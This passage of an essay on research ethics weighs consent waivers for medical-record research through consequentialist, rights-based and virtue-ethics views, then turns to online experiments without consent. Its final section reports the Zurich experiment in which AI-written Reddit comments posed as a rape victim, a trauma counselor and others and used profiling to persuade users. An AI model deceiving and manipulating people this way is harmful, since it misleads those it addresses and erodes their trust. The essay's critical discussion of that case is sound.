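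In other cases, the duty of easy rescue requires much less than utilitarianism does, which Porsdam Mann and colleagues consider an advantage. They cite an estimate that ending world hunger would cost $267 billion a year, or $222.50 for each person in the developed world. That seems like a small sum, but there are many other worthy projects, and a utilitarian has to keep giving until the next sacrifice would hurt her more than it helps others, which might mean giving up a kidney. The duty of easy rescue requires only small sacrifices, so it is a rule that consequentialists can often agree with rather than a consequentialist theory.

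The last step is the hardest to accept, because even if every patient ought to contribute, a database of a million people is almost as useful if any one of them is left out. A consequentialist could let a few thousand refuse if they don't differ much from everyone else. Porsdam Mann and colleagues waver on when consent can be dropped. In their conclusion, they would drop it where this is *necessary* for valuable research, mainly because asking can bias the results. But the procedure they propose for ethics committees allows any valuable study to go ahead without consent if its risks are clearly minimal.

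### When the risk is more than minimal

Some studies of records are riskier. There may be so few people with a rare disease that a reader could work out who they are, and a leak of psychiatric records can do more damage than a leak of people's heights. Porsdam Mann and colleagues want researchers to reduce such risks first, for instance by working in a secure building from which they can't remove any data. If the risk is still more than minimal, researchers should ask for consent. They may go ahead without it only if:

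- asking is impossible or impracticable, for example because many of the patients have died or moved;
- the public benefit *very significantly* outweighs the risks;
- the public knows enough about what is happening;
- anyone harmed will receive compensation.

If the research carries a significant possibility of grievous harm, they would allow it only in an overriding national or international emergency. Their example is a study of victims of extreme harassment, in which a leak could show violent people where their victims live.

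An act consequentialist would not require a study's benefits to outweigh its harms "very significantly". If a study does 60 units of good and 50 of harm, and no alternative does better, she has to approve it. But researchers tend to overestimate how useful their own work will be, so a rule that requires a wide margin may well have better results than one that requires a narrow margin. If a committee knows that forecasts are usually twice as high as they should be, it should expect about 30 units of good from this study and reject it, because the harm would be greater.

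The case for compensation is partly about fairness, since everyone benefits from the research while an unlucky few suffer the breaches. Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose paying victims from public funds without requiring proof of negligence. A consequentialist can support this if the money helps victims enough or makes the public more willing to accept the research. However, victims would still have to prove that a breach caused the harm, which is hard if they never learn of the breach.

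### Ploug's objections

Ploug rejects the argument at almost every step. He first objects that the first principle isn't about rescue, which means preventing harm, because it requires people to provide any large benefit they can at little sacrifice. If a child is happily bathing in a pond and an inflatable unicorn would delight her, a passerby has no duty to buy her one. Most people would agree with Ploug, but a consequentialist might not. If the delight is great and the cost trivial, the consequentialist will say that the passerby should buy the unicorn, unless he can do more good with the money.

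Ploug also argues that the benefits are too uncertain to create a duty, because so many studies never change what doctors do. A consequentialist can accept his point about failed research but will treat it as a reason to lower the expected benefit. That benefit can still outweigh a tiny risk if the research has a small chance of saving many people.

He adds that people can prevent harm in other ways that are more certain to work, such as donating bone marrow, giving to famine relief or supporting a hospice. A patient can do these things and still share her records. The comparison matters more for the government that pays for the research, since a million pounds spent searching records can't be spent on vaccines.

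Ploug's strongest objection is that breaches are only one of the harms. He also worries about prejudice, lost trust and unequal access to medicines. He notes that of 1,556 new drugs approved between 1975 and 2004, only 21 were for malaria, tuberculosis or the most neglected tropical diseases. He also worries that research may lead people to withdraw help from those they blame for their own illness. In 1993, for example, two surgeons argued in a medical journal that hospitals shouldn't offer coronary bypass surgery to smokers.

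A consequentialist has to count all of these harms, but most of them are poor reasons to require consent. Suppose a study finds that obese patients cost the health system more, and newspapers use the finding to mock them. An obese patient who had refused to take part would still have been mocked, because the study would have found the same thing without her. Asking each patient wouldn't have helped the people with malaria either. If the harm is great enough, a committee should stop the study or make the researchers change it. But asking people for consent may reduce anxiety and loss of trust. Ploug cites a survey in which 75 percent of Americans said that giving consent for every use of their samples in a national biobank would make them trust it more.

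Ploug admits that these harms may not outweigh the reasons for doing the research, but he thinks they are serious enough to cancel an individual's *duty* to take part. An act consequentialist can't agree, because if adding a patient's record would have the best outcome, the patient ought to contribute it, however serious the harms.

Ploug also argues that contributing a medical record differs from paying tax. Drawing on the philosopher Patricia Greenspan, he accepts that a government may tax people to pay for rescue and aid. But money is impersonal, and nobody can trace a particular taxpayer's pounds to a particular discovery. A medical record is about one person and contributes more directly to a specific study, so Ploug thinks the patient bears more responsibility for the result. Similarly, someone who carries explosives for terrorists is more to blame than someone who gives money to their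 organization. The analogy is a bit extreme for a study of kidney drugs, but it fits some cases. A woman who opposes abortion might hate the thought that her records had helped to improve an abortion drug, and a desire theorist can count that as a harm to her.

A duty doesn't automatically give other people permission to enforce it. Even if patients had a duty to take part in research, Ploug thinks the mere possibility of consent bias would be a weak reason to enforce that duty. Someone would have to show that the bias is common or likely in the study at hand, and that the mistaken results would harm patients.

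A consequentialist should agree that duty and enforcement are separate questions. A man may have a duty to visit his lonely uncle, but sending the police to make him go would do more harm than good. For the same reason, she can support a waiver of consent without first proving that patients have a duty to share their records, as long as the waiver would have better results than asking them. Much of the dispute between Ploug and Porsdam Mann and colleagues is about whether that duty exists, which has very little bearing on her decision.

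Ploug would rather let patients decide how often researchers ask for their consent. Under "meta consent", which he helped to develop, a patient can agree in advance to whole categories of research and choose to decide on other studies one at a time. He argues, correctly, that an ethics committee can't know what each patient values, and a consequentialist would want to know which patients mind the research most. But a committee can often make a good decision without knowing every patient's values, and many patients would never fill in the form to record their choices.

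### Waivers when researchers could easily ask

Many countries let ethics committees waive consent for research on identifiable records, but usually only if asking would be impracticable. Ballantyne and Schaefer (2018), in *Consent and the ethical duty to participate in health data research*, would drop that condition for data from public health systems because they think citizens have an obligation to share such data. They accept that an obligation to take part in research doesn't by itself justify making it compulsory, and they don't want to force anyone into a drug trial. But they think the obligation can justify reading someone's records without consent, because this interferes with her life much less.

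Some supporters of studying health records without consent call the data a public resource because taxpayers paid to collect it, it covers nearly everyone, and it can improve the health system that produced it. When critics object that many people get little benefit from medical research, these supporters reply that almost everyone benefits from clean water and vaccines, and that the patients with the most data are usually those who have received the most care. They also argue that if disadvantaged people withhold their records, health policies may fit them even worse than they do now.

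Under their proposal, a committee would ask whether a study serves the public good. Sponsors could not suppress the results, and nobody could patent or commercialize them. The committee would also weigh the study's value against its risks and consider whether it helps groups that researchers have neglected, such as pregnant women and newborns. Researchers would have to keep the data secure and remove as much identifying information as possible. Committees would publish their minutes, including those for rejected studies, and the public could search a database of approved studies.

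A consequentialist will like the attention to benefits, which US committees don't consider when deciding whether a study qualifies for the Common Rule's general waiver. She may doubt that the ban on patents is wise, because a company might not pay to turn a discovery into a drug if rivals could copy it immediately.

A consequentialist should probably also consider how easy it is to ask for consent. Suppose a clinic has 400 patients with a rare skin disease, and all of them come in every month. A nurse could ask each of them in two minutes, which would take about 13 hours in total, and 390 would say yes. Asking would take little effort, would probably please the patients and would barely affect the results. Ballantyne and Schaefer's rule wouldn't require the researchers to ask, but a consequentialist probably would. She treats practicability as a matter of degree and weighs the burden of asking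 against the good it would do, which neither a strict impracticability test nor its removal requires.

Song (2024), in *Waiving the consent requirement to mitigate bias in observational precision medicine research*, gives a different reason to rely less on consent. It often doesn't work, because patients frequently misunderstand what they sign and researchers may not yet know what they will later want to study. Song compares consent to a guard at the entrance to a room and data protection measures to guards inside, who work regardless of who gets in. Studies of existing records could then go ahead without consent if researchers protected the data strictly and assessed the risks beforehand. These safeguards address a patient's fear of a leak but not an objection to the research itself.

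### A test based on rights

Luke Gelinas, Alan Wertheimer and Franklin Miller start from the rights of the people in the study. Under their test, research without consent can be permissible only if asking for consent is impracticable. The research must also either infringe none of the participants' rights, or infringe a right only in a minor way and have enough expected social value to outweigh the infringement.

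It is strange that researchers may skip consent only when asking is impracticable, even if no right is at stake. O'Neil (2018) explains in *Consent in Clinical Research* that a person who consents waives a right, so if the researcher isn't infringing any, there is nothing to waive. A defender of the requirement might say that asking still shows respect. A consequentialist would instead say that asking when it is easy tends to do some good and little harm.

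The test depends heavily on which rights people have. O'Neil describes a study at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in which researchers injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the injections contained. The researchers argued that they didn't need to tell them because the injections posed no serious risk. O'Neil thinks they clearly infringed the patients' rights to decide what is done to their bodies, whatever the risk. Reading a file doesn't involve touching anyone, and O'Neil calls research on medical records without consent fairly uncontroversial if it protects confidentiality. But many people think researchers need consent to store leftover blood or tissue, although that doesn't involve touching the patient again either.

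All the studies in the table below use records from a public health system, and their results would be valuable and free for anyone to use.

| Study | Porsdam Mann and colleagues | Ballantyne and Schaefer | Gelinas, Wertheimer and Miller | Act consequentialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million patients, hard to reach; low risk | No need to ask | No need to ask | No need to ask | No need to ask |
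| 400 patients, easy to reach; low risk | No need to ask | No need to ask | Ask | Probably ask |
| 400 patients, impossible to reach; grave risk, enormous benefit | Only in an emergency | Don't do the study | Don't do the study | Do the study if the benefit is large enough |

The first row covers most of the research that people argue about. *Research on Medical Records without Informed Consent* (2008) calls the difficulty of finding everyone in a large study of old records "insuperable". The rights-based test and the consequentialist calculation agree in these cases. They also use some of the same figures, because judging whether social value outweighs an infringement requires estimating the social value.

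They disagree in the last row because the rights-based test doesn't treat a grave risk imposed without consent as a minor infringement, and it makes no exception for very large benefits. They can also disagree about harmless studies. If a researcher reads a file out of idle curiosity and nothing comes of it, a hedonist finds no harm, while someone using the rights-based test may find a small infringement with no social value to outweigh it.

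The disagreement is harder when researchers could ask for consent but expect the answers to bias the study. Suppose the sickest of the 400 skin patients would refuse. *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?* points out that asking can bias a study and still be practicable, because the researchers can carry out the study even if it won't answer their question. On that reading, the skin study fails the rights-based test, though it may pass if asking also counts as "impracticable" when it is likely to give the wrong answer.

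O'Neil thinks it matters a great deal why researchers want to skip consent. They can skip it because asking would take too much time and money, without assuming that anyone would refuse. O'Neil calls expected refusals a "highly questionable" justification, because they ought to stop the researchers from going ahead. Australia's guidelines contain a similar idea. According to *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research*, a committee there can waive consent only if it has no likely reason to think that people would have refused.

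A consequentialist should treat an expected refusal as evidence that the study would upset people or frustrate their wishes, but she can't treat it as decisive. In Geneva, far more patients failed to answer the hospital's letter than refused, so researchers can avoid most of O'Neil's objection and keep most of the data by leaving out only those who refused. They can't do this for the skin patients, because the refusals themselves cause the bias there.

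The same disagreement arises between researchers and ethics committees. In interviews for *Points of contention*, researchers typically weighed a study's benefits against the difficulty of getting consent, so they thought a very useful study needed consent less. Committee members saw the relationship between usefulness and consent differently. One researcher pointed out that every patient had signed a hospital form agreeing to future research, but "got shot down at the committee", which said that the form covered only audits.

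### Why care.data failed

In the early 2010s, England's health service planned a large scheme of this kind, called care.data, which would add data from family doctors to the data it already collected from hospitals. Patients could opt out, but the health service would not ask for their consent. So many patients and doctors objected that the government suspended the scheme and later abandoned it.

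Porsdam Mann and colleagues mainly blame poor communication. People who have never heard of a scheme can't opt out of it. The government meant to send a leaflet to 99 percent of households, but fewer than a third of people in a BBC poll said they had received it. An official oversight panel called the leaflet "not fit for purpose", and there was no national television campaign.

Another analysis that Ballantyne and Schaefer cite suggests that better leaflets might not have been enough. Patients didn't have good reasons to trust the people who would handle the data, and weren't sure that the scheme was for the public good. The scheme also seemed to change the job of family doctors, who had always kept their patients' secrets. Ballantyne and Schaefer consider this kind of backlash the biggest barrier to their own proposal. They want legislatures to adopt the proposal openly after a public debate,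 rather than have regulators quietly adjust the rules.

Care.data gives consequentialists a reason to favor informing the public, even though nobody knows how many patients avoided their doctors because of it. A scheme that the public rejects produces no research. Suppose, with invented figures, that a poorly publicized scheme would be worth 100 units if it survived but has a 40 percent chance of collapse. A well-publicized one would be worth 90, because more people would opt out, but has a 5 percent chance of collapse. The expected values are 0.6 × 100 = 60 and 0.95 × 90 = 85.5, so even a government that cares only about results should spend the money on telling people.

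It is less clear whether the public wants researchers to ask for consent as well as inform people about the research. In *A survey of patient perspectives on the research use of health information*, 79.6 percent of patients trusted ethics committees to decide when consent was necessary, but about 67 percent agreed that researchers should always ask, even to use data with the names removed. Nearly half of the patients must have agreed with both statements, perhaps because they trusted the committees to always require consent.

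### What the law allows

European law is moving toward letting researchers use records unless patients object. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that came into force in March 2025, will require hospitals and other holders of health data to make most of it available for research from March 2029. Researchers will apply to a national body for a permit and analyze the data, with names removed, in a secure computing environment. Nobody will ask patients for consent, but they can opt out at any time without giving a reason. The regulation forbids some uses, such as setting insurance premiums or deciding whether to offer someone a job.

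These national bodies look much like the research authority that Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed in 2016, but the opt-out gives patients more control than that proposal did. Member states may still pass laws that let public bodies use the records of people who have opted out, for certain important purposes, if they can't get the information in time another way. An act consequentialist would want an exception like this for a dangerous epidemic. A rule consequentialist would worry about how often governments would use it, since patients who discover that their refusal was overridden may not trust later promises.

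In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 clarifies that scientific research can be commercial and privately funded, in contrast to Ballantyne and Schaefer's ban on commercializing results. It also lets people consent to an area of research when the exact studies can't yet be specified. The Act doesn't remove doctors' duty of confidentiality, so researchers in England and Wales generally still need special approval under an older law to obtain confidential patient information without consent.

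The Act also relaxes the duty to tell people about new research on data they have already provided, if telling them would take disproportionate effort. The European Commission proposed a similar exemption for researchers in November 2025, as part of wider changes to EU data law. Contacting a million people takes a lot of effort, but a public notice costs very little, and *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* argues that telling people they are in a study respects them even when their permission isn't needed. After care.data, a consequentialist should be reluctant to save money by telling patients less.

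## What does virtue ethics ask of a researcher?

A researcher can have every permission the law requires and still behave badly with a million records. She might read more than she needs, repeat a story from the files at dinner, or keep a copy at home. Virtue ethicists judge her conduct by asking how a person of good character would act in her place.

Kawall (2014), in *Qualified Agent and Agent-Based Virtue Ethics and the Problems of Right Action*, sets out the most influential version of this test, by the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse. On her account, an act is right if and only if a virtuous person would characteristically do it in the same circumstances. The word "characteristically" excludes what a good person might do when drugged or exhausted. Hursthouse makes an exception for tragic dilemmas, such as when a parent must pick one child to save or lose them all. Even if the parent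 makes the right decision, her act may be too terrible to call right.

To apply the test of what a virtuous person would do, a researcher needs to know what such a person is like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), a virtue is a deep-seated disposition to notice, feel and choose in certain ways *for certain reasons*. Someone who deals honestly only because honesty is the best policy isn't an honest person. By the same standard, a researcher who guards her patients' files only because a leak would end her career isn't discreet, even if nothing ever leaks. A virtuous researcher also needs practical wisdom, which means knowing what matters in a situation and how to do good effectively. This includes thinking about consequences, so a well-meaning researcher who never considered what a leak could do to her patients would be reckless.

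### Six virtues and their opposites

In *Researching with Integrity*, Bruce Macfarlane, a professor of higher education, links six virtues to the stages of a research project. Following Aristotle, he places each virtue between two vices, a lack of it and an excess of it.

| Stage | Too little | Virtue | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Cowardice | Courage | Recklessness |
| Negotiating access | Manipulativeness | Respectfulness | Partiality |
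| Gathering data | Laziness | Resoluteness | Inflexibility |
| Creating results | Concealment | Sincerity | Exaggeration |
| Publishing | Boastfulness | Humility | Timidity |
| Reflecting | Dogmatism | Reflexivity | Indecisiveness |

Macfarlane offers the list as an illustration. It leaves out discretion and justice, which matter a great deal when the data are medical. He describes respectfulness, the virtue most relevant to privacy and consent, as treating a research subject as a person and not simply as a resource. Manipulative researchers fail to tell people that they are subjects, mislead them about their involvement, or reveal their identities without consent.

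One contributor to Macfarlane's book had interviewed fellow professionals at a few institutions in a small country. She had promised them anonymity and was letting them check and correct their own transcripts, and her supervisor told her not to worry. She still lay awake, because any well-informed reader could work out who had said what. She planned to move the most revealing details into a confidential appendix for her examiners. Few rules would require this kind of respectfulness. But a fully honest person would also have asked the interviewees what they thought "anonymity" meant, which she admits she was reluctant to do in case it caused trouble.

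### Reading records in secret

Suppose a doctor is about to start a diabetes trial. Her hospital password opens every patient's record, and she reads forty records, names included, to see who might be suitable. She has no permission to do this and tells nobody. She finds twelve good candidates, the trial starts a month early, and no patient is worse off.

A consequentialist who counts only felt harms will find little to object to, just as Doyle finds nothing wrong with a perfect voyeur. The consequentialist can point out that a doctor who does this once will probably do it again and may be less lucky. But even if the doctor retires as soon as the trial begins, a virtue ethicist can still condemn how she behaved that evening. She took, without asking, information the patients had given to somebody else, and by doing it secretly she avoided explaining herself to them. An honest person would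 have gone to the ethics committee first, or asked the clinic to write to the patients.

A good person may sometimes read a stranger's file. Although the physician Edmund Pellegrino firmly defended the bond between doctor and patient, he points out (2001) that researchers needed to study individual patients' records carefully to connect smoking with cancer. A good researcher with permission would read what the study requires and skip unrelated details, such as notes on a patient's divorce.

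Secrecy is not always manipulative, either. Macfarlane notes that sociologists defend going undercover among football hooligans because the hooligans would behave differently if they knew. The doctor cannot use this defence, since asking first would not have changed what was in the records.

### Pressing a reluctant patient

One of the twelve candidates says he would rather not join. The doctor, who has treated him for years, asks again at his next two appointments and mentions how hard it has been to find people. Eventually he signs. The trial drug improves his health, and he is quite pleased.

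Pressing the patient to enroll had a good outcome. The doctor didn't lie to him or threaten him, so it isn't even clear that his consent was invalid. A virtue ethicist will object that she used his dependence on her to get something she wanted. Pellegrino thinks sick people are entitled to protection from exploitation by the person who invites their trust. He complained that health plans turn doctors into double agents by rewarding them for cutting costs. A doctor who recruits her own patients for research has similarly divided loyalties. The fact that she turned out to be right about the drug doesn't excuse her, because she wasn't pressing him for his sake.

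A doctor can ask a patient twice without pressuring him. If the patient refused because he wrongly thought the trial involved surgery, a kind doctor would explain it again. It takes practical wisdom to tell a patient who has misunderstood from one who has made up his mind, and a doctor who needs to recruit participants is badly placed to judge.

### Keeping data just in case

When the trial ends, the doctor keeps the file of names and results on her computer because it might be useful. Adding up the outcomes will often show that this is wrong, since a file with no use can only do harm. But suppose the file has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a useful discovery and a one in 10,000 chance of leaking, and the discovery would do as much good as the leak would do harm. Then keeping the file has a positive expected value.

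A virtue ethicist would want to know what the researcher told the patients. If she said that their information was for the diabetes trial, she treats it as her own by keeping it for any use that might come up later. Researchers can easily be careless about such assurances without meaning any harm. McNamee, Olivier and Wainwright, in *Research Ethics in Exercise, Health and Sports Sciences*, observe that student researchers quite often promise anonymity and then undo the promise by thanking people and places in their acknowledgments.

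Deleting everything isn't obviously virtuous either. If the doctor destroys a file that could have answered the next question about diabetes, somebody may have to take blood from several hundred more sick people. Another contributor to Macfarlane's book, an ecologist, faced a similar problem during a PhD in the High Arctic, after realizing that the sampling was damaging the fragile plant communities it was supposed to help protect. Twelve years later, the ecologist had won funding for a student to work with existing data instead. A thoughtful researcher would ask patients at the start whether she may keep their data, and tell them what she would use it for.

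### Trust that a patient has already placed

The doctor's patients confided in her because they trusted her. According to the argument from future trust, she should ask for their consent so that people will keep trusting doctors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on informed consent contrasts this with a backward-looking argument that she should ask to honor the trust her patients have already placed in her. The entry connects one form of the backward-looking argument, based on the virtue of trustworthiness, with a 1993 book by Pellegrino and the bioethicist David Thomasma.

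Pellegrino's reasoning starts from the experience of illness. A sick person is anxious and dependent and in the end has to trust somebody. A doctor who offers help invites that trust, and in doing so promises to decide well and in the patient's interests. *Ethics of the fiduciary relationship between patient and physician* quotes Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who similarly call the doctor a trustee for the patient's medical welfare.

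This avoids the problems that secret violations raise for the argument from future trust. If the doctor betrays her patient, she wrongs the patient himself, even if nobody ever finds out.

However, a patient may trust his doctor to decide *for* him. The encyclopedia entry describes how informed consent replaced an older medical ethic based on trust in doctors' decisions, and a doctor might honor that trust by doing what she thought best. The backward-looking argument is more convincing for research than for treatment. A patient may assume that everything his doctor does is for his benefit. If she enrolls him in a trial for the sake of future patients, he is mistaken, and if she says nothing, she takes advantage of his mistake.

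Pellegrino suggests that when professions lose their integrity, the people who depend on them demand more control to protect themselves. If he is right, patients ask for consent forms partly because they no longer rely on doctors' character.

The backward-looking argument also doesn't cover people who never trusted the researcher. Suppose a scientist on a night train pricks a sleeping passenger's finger and takes a drop of blood for her collection. He has never met her, so she betrays no trust, yet she wrongs him almost as much as his own doctor would by doing it. The scientist who studies a hospital's records can at least be honest about where they came from, because the patients trusted the hospital and she arguably takes on its obligations along with its files, but this reasoning doesn't apply to the passenger. A virtue ethicist can call taking his blood unjust and disrespectful, but then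 trust isn't what makes consent necessary in general. Perhaps trust only explains why the same act is worse when one's own doctor does it.

### What should a committee approve?

An ethics committee reviewing applications would get little help from being told to approve whatever a virtuous researcher would do. Kawall quotes a 1984 objection by the philosopher Robert Louden that it is hard to work out what an imaginary good person would do in our position, and that her explanation, if she gave one, might not be very enlightening.

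Hursthouse replies that we can ask someone wiser than ourselves, and that ordinary moral words give us plenty of guidance. Her "v-rules" tell people to do what is honest or kind and to avoid what is dishonest or cruel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on virtue ethics adds that we have many more words for vices than for virtues. Its list of vice terms includes "indiscreet", "presumptuous", "grasping" and "inconsiderate", each of which fits something the diabetes doctor did. A committee could turn these words into questions, such as whether a researcher wants more data than her study needs, or would mind if the patients heard how she got it.

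But v-rules can conflict. In another case from Macfarlane's book, a legal researcher had arranged interviews in an open prison, and a younger colleague gave one prisoner the impression that the team would take his case to the commission that reviews possible wrongful convictions. The senior researcher wrote to explain that they couldn't. The prisoner withdrew, most of the other interviewees followed, and the project stopped, although its funder wanted the researcher to give in. Honesty alone doesn't settle whether the researcher acted with integrity, because an honest person corrects a false impression but might also feel bound to do what her colleague had led the prisoner to expect.

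Virtue ethicists answer that principles conflict too, and that people need judgment to apply them. According to the encyclopedia, utilitarians and deontologists have often agreed on general rules but taken opposite sides on a particular issue. Ethics committees do much the same. For example, hospitals disagreed about whether one study of children's records needed consent.

A committee also can't see much of an applicant's character. It reads only a plan, in which applicants can learn to sound humble, and according to the encyclopedia, even a series of actions is poor evidence of a virtue if you don't know the person's reasons. Macfarlane seems to accept this, since he thinks that living out the virtues is a personal challenge that a committee can't monitor. He complains that researchers come to treat approval as a formality, and cites a survey of more than 3,000 health scientists in which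 over 7 percent admitted to getting around some minor requirement on the treatment of human subjects. McNamee and colleagues note that Germany had well-developed policies on research conduct when its doctors committed their worst abuses.

Virtue ethics has more to offer the people who train researchers than the people who approve studies. *Fostering Research Integrity through Training* describes VIRT²UE, a European project that prepares trainers to teach research integrity through reflection on complicated real-life situations. A committee deciding whether a promising drug justifies a 1 percent risk of serious injury still has to weigh the benefits against the risks. A wise member would do the same, but her wisdom wouldn't provide a figure for the others to use.

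### Driver's consequentialist virtues

The appeal to a virtuous person in Hursthouse's test may explain little. If a good doctor leaves the records closed, she presumably has a reason, and that reason seems to be what makes opening them wrong. Kawall attributes an objection of this kind to several philosophers, including Julia Driver. Saving a drowning man is right because it saves his life, not because a virtuous person would do it. Hursthouse can agree, because she explains the virtues partly by what is good for human beings and doesn't try to define every moral idea in terms of virtue. But the more she relies on what is good for people, the closer she comes to consequentialism.

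Driver, a consequentialist, argued in 2001 that a trait is a virtue *because* it tends to produce good. Discretion qualifies if patients speak more freely to discreet doctors and fewer secrets get out. This theory lets a consequentialist criticize the diabetes doctor's character even when she happens to cause no harm, because doctors who use records without permission and pressure reluctant patients usually do harm.

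Driver's account still lets us judge a single act by its results. Suppose, with invented figures, that a discreet researcher decides 100 times in her career not to open a private file, and that 95 of those decisions have the best outcome. In the other five, the file held information that could have spared the patient a serious illness, though she could not have known this. Discretion is a virtue on Driver's account, but a consequentialist who judges by actual outcomes must say that the researcher acted wrongly five times. By Hursthouse's test, she acted rightly every time, provided that a virtuous person who knew only what she knew would also have left the files closed.

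The two views also differ about motives. A researcher might tell the truth throughout her career only because she has concluded that lying wouldn't benefit her. If her disposition to tell the truth reliably does good, Driver has no obvious reason to deny that it is a virtue, whereas Hursthouse would say that the researcher isn't honest.

Finally, Driver and virtue ethicists disagree about whether discretion would still be a virtue if the facts were different. If nosy doctors caught so many missed diagnoses that nosiness did more good than discretion, Driver would have to call nosiness a virtue, while a virtue ethicist could say that patients were benefiting from a vice. Driver can reply that nosiness actually does more harm than good, which is surely true. But most people don't think they need to know that to decide that a doctor who reads patients' files for fun has a bad character.

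## How do the three approaches judge experiments on people online?

A doctor who reads patients' files for fun leaves the patients as they were, but researchers who work online can also change what people read or argue with them under a false name. They can do this to thousands of people before anyone notices. Three well-known disputes concern Facebook profiles that sociologists released in 2008, news feeds that Facebook altered for an experiment published in 2014, and AI-written comments on Reddit that came to light in 2025. In all three cases, the researchers didn't ask the people involved for their consent.

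### A class of students on Facebook

In 2006, a team led by the Harvard sociologist Jason Kaufman began downloading the Facebook profiles of a college's entire first-year class for a project called Tastes, Ties, and Time. Nearly all of the 1,640 students were on Facebook. Facebook and the college gave permission, and an ethics committee approved the plan, but nobody told the students. In September 2008, the team removed the names and offered the first year's data to other researchers, who had to promise not to identify anyone. The team described the source only as a private college in the northeastern United States.

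Michael Zimmer, who studies information ethics, soon worked out that the college was Harvard without opening the data. He explains in *"But the data is already public"* (2010) that he used the public codebook, which gave the size of the class and listed majors with unusual names. The codebook also showed that some home states had only one student each, so a classmate with the data could have quickly found that student's friendships and favorite music. The team took the data offline, and no student seems to have been harmed.

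A consequentialist can make a decent case for collecting the profiles without asking the students. Sociologists rarely see a complete network, and refusals damage network data more than most other kinds of data. If 70 percent of students agree to take part, and friends decide independently, researchers see both people in only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of friendships. Releasing the data is harder to defend, because the team could have merged the rare home states and let outsiders analyze the data on a secure computer. Those steps would have kept most of the benefit and removed most of the risk.

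Kaufman replied that anyone who wanted to know these things about a student could look on Facebook. If so, the release added almost no risk, and a consequentialist could forgive it. But the assistants who downloaded the profiles belonged to the college's Facebook network and, as Zimmer points out, could see pages that students had shown only to other people at Harvard. On Nissenbaum's theory, moving those pages into a research archive breaks the norms under which the students shared them.

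Under Gelinas, Wertheimer and Miller's test, researchers may skip consent only if asking is impracticable, and this team could have asked everyone in the class by email. A virtue ethicist would give the team credit for removing the names. However, Kaufman said its members were sociologists, not technologists, and a careful person who knew that would have asked a technologist to try to identify the college first.

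People still disagree about whether researchers may freely study what others post in public. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a 2024 paper on posts from a Reddit forum about schizophrenia. The journal retracted the paper after forum members complained that nobody had asked for their consent and that readers might identify them. Only 13.9 percent of studies using Reddit data mentioned an ethics review.

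### A week of altered news feeds

For one week in January 2012, Facebook experimented on the news feeds of 689,003 people. Some saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, others saw fewer containing negative words, and control groups had posts left out at random. Software then counted the emotional words in each person's own posts. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative ones. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations.

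Facebook didn't tell users about the experiment before or afterwards. The paper argued that they had given informed consent by accepting the company's data use policy, but journalists found that the policy didn't mention research until four months after the experiment. The journal published an expression of concern.

Kramer and his coauthors argued that even a tiny effect matters when it reaches so many people. A consequentialist can accept that, but must then multiply the harms by the number of people too. About 155,000 people were shown fewer positive posts. If a gloomier week pushed one in 10,000 of them into a serious depression, that would be about 15 people, too few to show up in the average. But Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw without knowing how this affected them. If the experiment had led the company to improve the feed even slightly for all its users, the benefit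 could have been far larger than the harm, so the verdict depends on how likely Facebook was to make that improvement.

Kramer, who worked at Facebook, wrote after the outcry that the benefits of the paper may not have justified all the anxiety it caused. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer worried more about the outcry itself. In *Misjudgements will drive social trials underground*, a 2014 comment in *Nature*, she and several colleagues argued that such criticism could lead companies to run the same experiments and keep the results to themselves. A consequentialist has to count both the distress of people who had heard about the study and the effect of the criticism on what companies do next.

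The rights-based test required Facebook to ask users first, because it could have sought volunteers to try different versions of the feed without saying what would change. This holds even though a rights theorist may doubt that anyone has a right to a particular selection of posts. As for character, Kramer said the team wanted to know whether friends' cheerful posts made people feel left out, which shows concern for users, and whether gloomy posts made them avoid Facebook, which is at least partly a business concern. Publishing the results was honest, but a considerate researcher would also have put a short notice in each person's feed when the week ended.

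### AI-written comments on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to commenters who change their view. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI. *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program’* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) compares the Zurich experiment with Facebook's study.

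The researchers began with 34 accounts, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). Within two weeks, 21 had been shadow-banned, meaning their posts were hidden from other users without the account owner being told. The other 13 stayed in use. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments, which earned 137 deltas. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) reports that the researchers found their AI to be three to six times as successful as human commenters.

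According to the moderators' announcement, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers also profiled some of the users they were trying to persuade. Search Engine Journal reports that the moderators complained that the ethics committee had reviewed a plan for arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalized arguments without consulting it again. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it.

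The university's ethics committee had warned beforehand that the study was "exceptionally" challenging and advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, and the researchers followed neither recommendation.

The researchers disclosed the experiment to the moderators, who told the forum's members and complained to the university. The university formally warned the lead researcher, but at first replied that the risks were minimal and the findings too important to suppress. Reddit's chief lawyer announced "formal legal demands". The researchers then apologized and abandoned plans to publish, and Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they permanently stopped using the data.

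The university later told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left before the experiment started, so the researchers, not the university, were responsible (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). Zurich's data protection commissioner had not opened a formal investigation, partly because it wasn't clear whom to investigate. Neither Reddit's legal demands nor the university's own inquiry seems to have led to a public result. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a paper by other researchers, analyzes the AI's comments, which became public after the experiment ended, on the grounds that ignoring such episodes doesn't make persuasive AI less risky.

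### Was the secrecy worth it?

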